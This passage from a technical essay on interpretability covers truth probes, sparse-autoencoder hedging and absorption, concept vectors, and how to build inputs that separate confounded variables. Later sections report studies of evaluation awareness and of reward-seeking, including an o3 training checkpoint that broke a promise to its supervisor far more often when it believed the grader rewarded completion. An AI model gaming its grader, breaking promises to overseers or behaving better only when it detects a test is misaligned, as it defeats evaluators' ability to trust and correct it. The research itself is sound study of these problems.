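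There are probably other confounders that nobody has tested. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. All of the new probe's averages were at least 0.900 across the three models, but it scored lower on fictional worlds, falling to 0.693 in Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

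### Transfer that wording can't explain

The best evidence that probes can read something close to truth comes from transfer between unrelated topics. Garg compared the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark had published for two Llama-2 models with those of a classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in each statement. Wording alone identified 97% to 99% of true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a high probe score within those datasets means little. But wording that works for one topic should be useless for an unrelated one:

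| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Affirmative and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Affirmative cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Statements that compare numbers and statements that translate Spanish have almost nothing in common except that both can be true or false. A probe trained on one kind that classifies the other with 97% accuracy must be detecting something general that the model has computed.

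The successes and failures also fit the aliasing argument. Both successful probes were trained on a relation and its opposite. The probes that failed were trained on only one, so truth always coincided with a simpler variable in their training data. For example, the first number is always larger in true "larger than" statements and always smaller in true "smaller than" statements. The far transfers worked better than the near ones because their training data separated truth from that variable.

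Text probability could still explain successful transfer, since true statements about numbers and about Spanish are both more probable than false ones. Results from von Klinski and colleagues count against this, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, where the probes trained on true and false statements scored 0.982 and 1.000 when the false answer was more probable.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the successes with the failures. It proposes that models have both a general truth direction and directions that work only in particular domains, and that how widely a probe works depends on the mixture of these it has learned. A measure of how closely two probes' directions align predicted how well one would transfer to the other's domain, with an *R²* of at least 0.95. The domain-specific directions were better at changing the model's behaviour, so the general direction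 may be more useful for monitoring a model than for controlling it.

More varied training data also help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and tested whether they could detect when a model's answer under pressure contradicted a belief it had stated separately. In the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, one type of probe was nearly perfect, but so was a score based on the model's own report, so the probe added little. The probe had a clear advantage in some other models, including the smallest Qwen3.5.

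Even a probe that passes all these tests might track what the model believes instead of what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so truth and the assistant's belief coincide in their data. *Social Priors* comes closer to separating them. It fitted a general truth direction once, in Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged to 15 models. The probe's AUROC on new true and false statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, but at a 1% false-positive rate it found only half of the true statements in the median model.

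*Social Priors* also applied the direction to claims from four "worlds" in models that had each learned to accept one of them. In all 12 cases that allowed the test, negating the claims lowered the probe's reading for the world the model accepted and raised it for the three it rejected. If the direction tracked facts about the real world, this pattern should not depend on which world a model had learned, so the direction seems to track the model's beliefs.

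## Is the proxy in the network or in the method that reads it?

A probe or a sparse autoencoder may mix two variables that the network represents separately, or pick out a proxy when the network also represents the variable itself. Before researchers attribute a mixture or a proxy to a network, they need to know whether their method could have produced it.

### One direction for two variables

A sparse autoencoder has a limited dictionary of directions. Each direction and the weights that compute its strength form a unit, usually called a "latent", although it need not match any latent variable. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few units tends to mix correlated variables in one unit.

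Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular directions *f₁* and *f₂*, each of length 1. A picture shows a dog with probability 0.1, another animal with probability 0.2, and no animal with probability 0.7. The activations *a* are *f₁ + f₂*, *f₁* and zero, respectively.

Let the autoencoder have a single unit with a direction *w* of length 1, the same weights for reading and writing, and no bias. It computes the strength *w·a* and reconstructs the activations as (*w·a*)*w*, so its squared error is |*a*|² − (*w·a*)². On average this is

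*0.4 − wᵀMw*,

where *M*, the average of *aaᵀ*, has rows (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The 0.3 is the probability of an animal. The other entries are 0.1 because "dog" never occurs without "animal". The error is smallest when *w* is the top eigenvector of *M*, the direction that *M* stretches most:

*w ≈ 0.92 f₁ + 0.38 f₂*.

| Picture | Probability | Error if *w = f₁* | Error with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
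| No animal | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Another animal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.146 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 1 | 0.293 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.059 |

The mixture has a lower average error because squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones. If the autoencoder can also learn a bias, the weights change only slightly, to 0.91 and 0.42.

The mixed unit is active for every animal, with a strength of 0.92 for most animals and 1.31 for dogs. A researcher who looks at all the pictures that activate it would call it an animal unit, but one who takes the common shortcut of looking at just the strongest cases would see only dogs. Neither could tell from the unit alone that the network has a separate direction for each variable.

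### Hedging in trained autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. They trained single-unit autoencoders on artificial activations with two perpendicular directions, and varied how the two variables were related:

| How the variables are related | What the unit learned | Does a stronger sparsity penalty prevent mixing? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | *f₁* | no mixing to prevent |
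| *f₂* occurs only with *f₁* | *f₁* plus some *f₂* | no |
| *f₂* is more likely with *f₁* | *f₁* plus some *f₂* | yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| *f₂* is less likely with *f₁* | *f₁* minus some *f₂* | no |

In the second case, *f₁* was active on a quarter of the inputs and *f₂* on a fifth of those. The unit's weight on *f₂* was about a quarter of its weight on *f₁*, close to the 0.24 given by the eigenvector calculation. The sparsity penalty helps only in the third case, where mixing makes the unit active on extra inputs. In the third and fourth cases, an autoencoder with two units recovered both directions, so the correlation causes mixing only when there are too few units.

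Autoencoders for language models probably always have too few units, since even very large ones seem to miss some variables. The researchers looked for hedging by adding 64 units to autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2b and continuing to train them, alongside copies without the new units. If an old unit had mixed in a variable that now has its own unit, the old unit's direction should lose that variable's component.

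The old directions changed more along the new units than along random directions at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 units. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 units or fewer. In one case, a new unit responded to style sheets in web page code. The old unit whose direction lost the most along the new one responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

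Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Two training runs may diverge along the directions that new units tend to learn, even without hedging. The dependence on dictionary size is better evidence of hedging, because the toy experiments predict it.

### Absorption

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes another error, absorption, more common. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave an autoencoder four units for four variables. When the variables were independent, it recovered all four. When one variable occurred only together with another, more general one, the unit for the general variable stopped responding whenever the specific variable was present, and the unit for the specific variable represented both.

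The sparsity penalty explains why. In the animal example, separate units for "animal" and "dog" would both activate with strength 1 for a dog, for a total of 2. A unit with the direction (*f₁ + f₂*)/√2 reconstructs the same activations perfectly with a strength of 1.41. The autoencoder's loss is therefore lowest with one unit for dogs and another for all animals except dogs.

The same thing happened with spelling in Gemma-2-2B. One unit responded to most words that begin with S but not to "short", which activated a different unit. The second unit's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the main unit's was. But the second unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

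Chanin and colleagues then switched off the "short" unit, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the unit before switching it off, there was little effect. The network therefore represented and used the fact that "short" begins with S, and the exception came from how the autoencoder had divided up the activations.

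They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main units are completely inactive and one other unit has most of the effect.

Hedging adds some of the specific variable to the general unit, while absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which small groups of units must also reconstruct the activations on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging. *Feature Hedging* reports that giving the smaller groups less weight in training improved several measures of quality. But no single weight removes both errors when some specific variables are much more common than others.

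### When the network itself is short of room

The same arithmetic applies to a narrow layer in a network as to a narrow autoencoder. Elhage found that a small network with room for only one of two correlated variables, *a* and *b*, represents their principal component, (*a + b*)/√2, and ignores the difference between them. In this case the mixture is in the network, so an autoencoder that recovers it is correct.

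In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied such mixing in data with realistic correlations. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so "December" in a passage also helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in some language models.

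Overlap of this kind was most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. On an artificial dataset of 12 variables correlated in a ring, a network with a ReLU output and fewer than six dimensions learned the same circular arrangement as a purely linear network. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the variables in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, it gave each variable a direction perpendicular to all the others.

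Prieto and colleagues note that interference from such overlap matches the signal less well on inputs whose correlations differ from those in training. If December and Christmas stopped occurring together, "December" would still add to the reconstruction of "Christmas". A mixture inside the network can therefore fail under a distribution shift much as a proxy does, while a mixture that exists only in an autoencoder doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

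### Supposed reasoning features

Sparse autoencoders can also favour a proxy when the dictionary is large enough. Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But words such as "wait" and "therefore" are also more common in those solutions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity biases autoencoders towards such cues.

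In their model, the activations on a piece of reasoning are

*h = a v₁ + b g*.

Here *v₁* is the direction of a cue that stays the same, and *g* is a random vector of average squared length 1, spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. The vector *g* represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The dictionary contains all *k* directions, so without a sparsity penalty the autoencoder could reconstruct *h* perfectly. With a penalty of *λ* times the sum of the strengths, the best solution shrinks each strength by *λ*/2, or to zero if its size is below *λ*/2.

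Let *a* and *b* be 1 and *λ* be 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9. If the varied part covers 10 directions, each has a typical size of about 0.32, and 59% of the varied part's squared length survives. If it covers 1,000 directions, each has a typical size of about 0.03, which is well below the threshold of 0.1. The theorem by Ma and colleagues limits the surviving share to

*2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)*,

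where *φ* is the density of the standard normal distribution. For 1,000 directions this is less than 0.2%. The network's activations still contain both parts, and only the sparse description has lost one of them. The theorem covers an idealised autoencoder, though, and real reasoning may have more structure than random variation has.

Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of language model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or short phrases into the web text. This alone significantly raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the features.

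The range includes small effects. In each of the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect. Scoring each feature by its best result across several ways of inserting words also raises the percentages. Even so, many of the candidate features respond to words that can appear without any reasoning.

For features that passed this test, a language model guessed what each one detected and wrote counterexamples. These were either texts without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern, such as "Let's break down", or paraphrases of reasoning that left the pattern out. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

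A feature had to withstand up to ten rounds of counterexamples aimed at its particular weaknesses, so one that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably have failed too. The result is good evidence that comparing two kinds of text is a poor way to find reasoning features, but it is not evidence that the networks lack representations of reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such representations may be spread over many features.

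### Concept vectors that follow something else

Supervised methods can make similar errors even though a researcher names the variable in advance. A concept vector is the direction that a linear probe, or a similar method, finds for a concept such as "car". *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested how much such a vector's accuracy shows about its meaning.

They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had misclassified as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect those images. Although none of these images contained the object, the second probe detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for chance.

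The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, partly because the second probe was trained on images the first had misclassified. The accuracy is more informative, because it shows that a probe can do well on a concept by using only what usually accompanies it. Visualisations suggested that the "car" probes responded partly to roads and plants, and some "building" probes to the upper corners of the picture, where the sky would be.

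When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead trained probes to match the exact area an object covered, the "car" vector responded more to shiny metal and less to roads. The network had not changed, so the emphasis on roads came from how they had fitted the first probe.

Correlated concepts can also produce overlapping vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in similar directions in networks trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. Beards and neckties are both common in pictures of men. When the researchers used the necktie vector to edit faces in an image generator, the edited faces also gained moustaches and glasses.

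One of their experiments shows how this can happen. They added a timestamp to some photographs and a white box to half of those with a timestamp, but to only a tenth of the others. Suppose the network has perpendicular directions *v_t* for the timestamp and *v_b* for the box. Their standard method subtracts the average activations without a timestamp from the average with one. Ignoring other correlated attributes, the result is

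*v_t + (0.5 − 0.1) v_b = v_t + 0.4 v_b*.

The vector for the timestamp is therefore a mixture, although the network keeps the two objects apart.

Erogullari and colleagues added a penalty that pushes concept vectors closer to perpendicular. The new vectors recognised their concepts almost as well as the old ones. The network had learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut for blond hair. Removing the new timestamp vector from its activations made it more accurate on pictures with timestamps. Removing the old vector helped less and clearly reduced accuracy on pictures without timestamps. But if a network does give two concepts overlapping directions, the penalty would hide that overlap.

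### Changing the data while the network stays the same

Researchers can test whether correlations in the data affect the method or the network by changing the data used for one and keeping the other fixed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They made pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated in the data for probes and autoencoders. The two language models did not change, so any loss of separation between the properties came from the methods.

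Linear probes identified the properties well and consistently until the correlation exceeded about 0.5, and they remained better than the autoencoders up to 0.9. One type of autoencoder, which learns from differences between the activations for pairs of sentences, stayed stable at all correlations. Most autoencoder features responded mainly to one property, but each property was usually spread over about ten features.

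This separation did not carry over to steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature and observe the effect. With standard autoencoders, steering the best feature for a property changed that property, on average, only 0.25 to 0.31 times as much as it changed all the unrelated properties combined. That total covers seven to nine unrelated properties, so the effect on each was smaller than the ratio suggests. These side effects appeared even when the correlation in the data was only 0.1.

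This mixing may be in the network or may come from the method used to measure it. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest normal activation, which may have pushed the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. They also measured most effects with probes on the last layer, and the probes could have mixed the properties.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, varied the network and the data used to probe it separately. They trained networks to diagnose skin cancer and added an artificial microscope lens to some of the pictures. One network was trained only on pictures without the lens, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a shortcut. As they increased the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the probe data, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens. Their own method, which estimates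 what each concept explains after accounting for the others, attributed less than 1%.

They also kept the test data fixed and varied the share of melanoma training pictures that had the lens, from none to 90%. The importance their method assigned to the lens in the network's output rose from about 0% to 43%. The method therefore responded to what the network had learned and hardly at all to the correlations in the test data. However, when two concepts explain the same variation, the method attributes that variation to the stronger one, so it could overlook the weaker part of a real mixture.

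### Evidence for a mixture in the network

In the example with dogs, the autoencoder's single unit has the direction 0.92*f₁* + 0.38*f₂* whether the autoencoder or the network mixed the variables. If the network keeps them apart, changing the activations along *f₂* alone should change its response to dogs but not to other animals. If its layer has only the mixed direction, no change to that layer can strengthen "dog" without also strengthening "animal". The changes should be no larger than those that ordinary inputs produce, or the network may respond in ways it normally would not.

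Agreement between methods is useful only if they have different weaknesses. Ten narrow autoencoders trained on the same activations would all tend to find the same eigenvector, so their agreement would add little. There would be stronger evidence that the mixture is in the network if it also appeared in a much wider autoencoder, which is less prone to hedging, and if a linear probe fitted to data without the correlation could not separate the variables either.

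Researchers can test a method on activations whose structure they know. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known features, with adjustable correlations and hierarchies. If an autoencoder mixes two features that were generated separately, it may also mix them when applied to a real network in which they are equally correlated. If it separates them in the artificial activations but mixes them in the real ones, the network is the more likely source of the mixing.

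## How to build inputs on which the candidates disagree

To separate two variables that always agree in the training data, researchers have to create inputs on which they differ, as they did by moving the coin in CoinRun. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate variables, including dull ones such as the input's length, format and wording.
2. Count how often each combination of their values occurs in the data used to train the network or fit the probe.
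3. Build inputs for the combinations that are missing or rare.
4. Record the signal on these inputs with the probe frozen.
5. Change the signal inside the network and check which candidate the output follows.

The second step requires counting combinations of all the candidates' values, because comparing candidates two at a time can miss a dependence among three. In Othello, a disc's colour matches its mine-or-yours label on about half of all occupied squares, so the two look unrelated as a pair, although either can be worked out from the other and whose turn it is. Two candidates that never agree are as hard to separate as two that always agree, because reversing a probe for one gives a probe for the other.

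For the third step, von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts in which the true answer broke an instruction. The probe in the fourth step stays frozen because a refitted probe may read a different direction.

### The number of inputs

Suppose there are eight yes-or-no candidates, A to H, and the signal tracks exactly one of them without error. Three inputs are enough to find out which one, if the candidates have these values:

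| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every candidate has a different column. If the signal is on for inputs 1 and 3 and off for input 2, it tracks F. Two inputs would allow only four response patterns, too few to distinguish eight candidates.

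Noisy responses require more inputs. If each response has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all three are right only 73% of the time. Using five different inputs for each row and taking the majority response raises this to 97%, but requires 15 inputs instead of three.

Identifying a mixture takes many more inputs, because the candidates have to vary independently of one another. Eight yes-or-no variables have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If the signal can depend on them in any way, all 256 need testing, because the responses to 255 don't determine the last. Assumptions reduce the number. If each variable adds a fixed amount to the signal regardless of the others, there are nine unknowns (eight amounts and a constant), and nine well-chosen inputs determine them. Allowing each pair of variables a joint effect adds 28 unknowns, for a total of 37.

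Designs that use fewer inputs give wrong results when their assumptions are false. For example, a signal might be +1 for a black disc in Othello and −1 for a white one. If black is to move and the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player to move, the signal is +1. Changing only "mine" to "theirs", or changing only the player to move and keeping the disc "mine", lowers the signal by 2, to −1. Someone who assumed that each change always has the same effect would expect −3 after both changes, but the signal is +1.

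### Tests and things that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it will look safer in tests than it is. Researchers have looked for this ability by fitting linear probes to benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. But benchmark questions tend to follow a rigid template, such as multiple choice, so the test context and the format usually occur together.

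Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built the two missing combinations. A language model rewrote chat requests as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test served as casual test prompts. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned only from the usual two sets, while another learned from all four. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

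| Prompts | Format | Context | Usual probe | Probe fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | benchmark | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Rewritten chat requests | benchmark | ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | casual | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | casual | ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe's output followed the format in all four sets. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone, without a template, barely changed its output, so formal language was not the cue.

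Devbunova concludes that the other probe learned the test context. That may be right, but the new design doesn't rule out other candidates. The probe's test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples, and all the prompts for ordinary use came from a single collection of chats, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. The opening lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and a single line of dialogue isn't much of a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test. The model may not recognise those prompts as tests, but the result is still some evidence against either probe being a general test detector.

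*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four sets to test the models' own judgements. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 open models separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the crossed sets, the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, but almost none of the rewritten chat requests.

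Nayan and colleagues also found a probe that seemed much more robust. Rewriting a set of questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight reduced Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe fitted to the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They take this as evidence that the internal representation survives when behaviour breaks down. But the rewrites changed the wording and did not vary context and format independently, so the probe could be tracking anything the rewrites preserved.

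The interventions are also hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pushing the activations in three layers towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed more often, and pushing them towards "deployment" made the requests succeed less often, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect, so this direction does affect the model's behaviour. But when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance with harmful requests fell by 4.8 points. If the direction stood for "I am being tested", one would expect steering towards "evaluation" to reduce compliance too, but it increased it, although this compares one model with an average over many.

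### Jam, ale or pie

Interchange interventions can make candidates disagree inside a network even when both input texts are ordinary. An example comes from research on binding, which is how a language model tracks which things in a text belong together.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B texts listing which object is in which box, starting, for example, with coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. They found a direction in the activations that encodes the order of mention. Pushing the activations for Box Z one step along this direction tended to change the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and further steps led to objects later in the list. This suggests that the model retrieves objects by their order in the text.

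But in ordinary text, other ways of looking things up give the same answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three of them, using texts like this one:

*Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?*

A model could answer "tea" because it belongs to the fourth pair, because it belongs to the pair that contains "Tim", or because an earlier step produced a pointer straight to the word "tea". To separate these, the researchers ran the model on a source text with a different question:

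*Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?*

They then copied the activations at the last token of the source text into the run on the original text. The model's answer depends on what those activations carry:

| What the copied activations carry | Value in the source | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pair | second | jam |
| The bound word in the question | Ann | ale |
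| A direct pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | – | tea |

One patch therefore gives a different answer for each candidate, and a fourth answer if it has no effect.

With 20 groups of words in the text, the model Gemma-2-2b-it relied almost entirely on position when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to a group in the middle, position explained only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the answers that matched none of the three candidates came from groups close to the right position. The positional signal was blurred across neighbouring groups, while the bound word and the pointer each still favoured a single group. Earlier studies with two or three groups had found strong evidence for position, probably because such short lists have almost no middle.

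Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms helps. A transformer reads from left to right, so the activations for "Tim" can't contain the word "tea", which comes later. When the question is "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find a name marked with "tea", and it relies more on the pointer. When the answer comes last in its group, the model relies more on the bound word.

The design still could not distinguish two candidates. An answer of "pie" could mean that the patch carried a pointer to "pie" or that it carried the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated these by changing the source text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text didn't mention. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to, but a finished answer would still come out as "cod". Patching at the layer they had been studying did not produce "cod", so the patch at that layer carried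 a pointer. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", which also shows that the model can name things missing from its text.

They then combined the mechanisms in a formula. Let *P*, *L* and *R* be the groups indicated by position, bound word and pointer. The score of group *i* is

*score(i) = w_P N(i; P, σ) + w_L [i = L] + w_R [i = R]*,

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. *N* is a bell curve centred on *P*, and its width *σ* depends on *P*. The weights *w_L* and *w_R* also depend on the group.

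Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that this model has 95% agreement with Gemma-2-2b-it. This figure is the similarity of two probability distributions over the 20 groups, averaged over many texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of answers predicted correctly. A uniform guess scores 0.50, and position alone scores 0.44 because it puts all its probability on one group and is often wrong. Leaving out position reduces the combined model's score to about 0.67, so the 0.95 is good evidence for a mixture.

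Identifying that mixture required far more data than telling three pure mechanisms apart. Each of the three indicated groups can be any of 20, which gives 8,000 combinations. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination, or 1.2 million in total, which was feasible only because a program could fill in the texts from templates.

### Separating what the grader wants from what people want

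Moving the coin in CoinRun separates two candidate aims, but some aims are harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's output. The model might aim to do what users or developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want. Describing a conflict between the two in the prompt doesn't reliably separate them, because capable models sometimes recognise that the prompt is a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

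Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed models' beliefs instead of their inputs by fine-tuning the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties prefer. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences.

Teaching a model only what the grader likes is not enough to distinguish a model that tries to please the grader from one that serves users, because the second might infer that users share the grader's taste. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read documents in which European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style.

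Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

*gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f*.

A model that uses *f* 90% of the time out of habit, regardless of who likes it, has a gap of 0. A model that uses *f* 90% of the time when the grader likes it and 10% of the time when users like it has a gap of 80 points. A model that follows users' preferences has a negative gap.

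The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, first tests the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three aims correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The paper attributes this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the result also shows that the method can miss an aim.

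They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while conflicts between other parties showed little change. In another experiment, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task completed and the other wanting honesty:

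| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, which is strong evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so it was already acting as if completion were what counted.

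This method requires fine-tuning the network, which can alter more than its target, as it did in the network that predicted orbits. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies removes the effects they share, but it doesn't remove every difference between the documents.

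The trend also comes from a single training run. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may be less inclined to seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also come from a poor set of documents. They needed many attempts to find documents that worked.

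### Candidates missing from the list

The procedure can choose only among the listed candidates. In the example with eight candidates and three inputs, every possible pattern of responses matches one of the eight, so a signal that tracks a ninth variable will always look like one of them. Extra inputs reduce this risk. Ten inputs allow 1,024 patterns, only eight of which match a listed candidate, so a signal unrelated to the list has less than a 1% chance of matching one by accident. A ninth variable closely correlated with a listed one could still go unnoticed.

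In research on binding, Dai and colleagues considered whether their direction encoded the order of mention or just the position of each token, and added filler words at the start of the text to separate the two. They did not consider two other candidates, the bound word and the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues included both and also kept a category for answers that fitted no candidate. Through that category, they discovered that the positional signal was blurred.

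A list of candidate aims may never be complete. Højmark and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, might influence a model more than any of the parties they tested.

### New cues in artificial inputs

An input built to separate two variables may introduce a third. When Devbunova used a language model to rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions, the model sometimes filled in the answers too. The usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when these answers were included and about 94% when they were removed, so the accidental cue had hidden part of the effect. Cue-conflict images have a similar flaw because their textures include pieces of outline. Inserting words into web text to test supposed reasoning features can also produce sentences that nobody would write. Building the missing combination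 of variables in two unrelated ways helps, because the two methods are unlikely to introduce the same cue.

An unfamiliar input can also change which variable the network uses. Suppose a network uses A on inputs that resemble its training data and B on all others. Inputs on which A and B conflict look unfamiliar, so testing with them would show the network using B, even though it used A for every answer in training. Interchange interventions between two ordinary texts reduce this risk, but the patched activations may still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

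Adding harmless filler text can alter a mixture. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups of words. The mixture stayed much the same at first, but as the filler grew, the bound word lost influence and position gained some. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The weights in their formula therefore apply to short lists and would have to be measured again for long documents.
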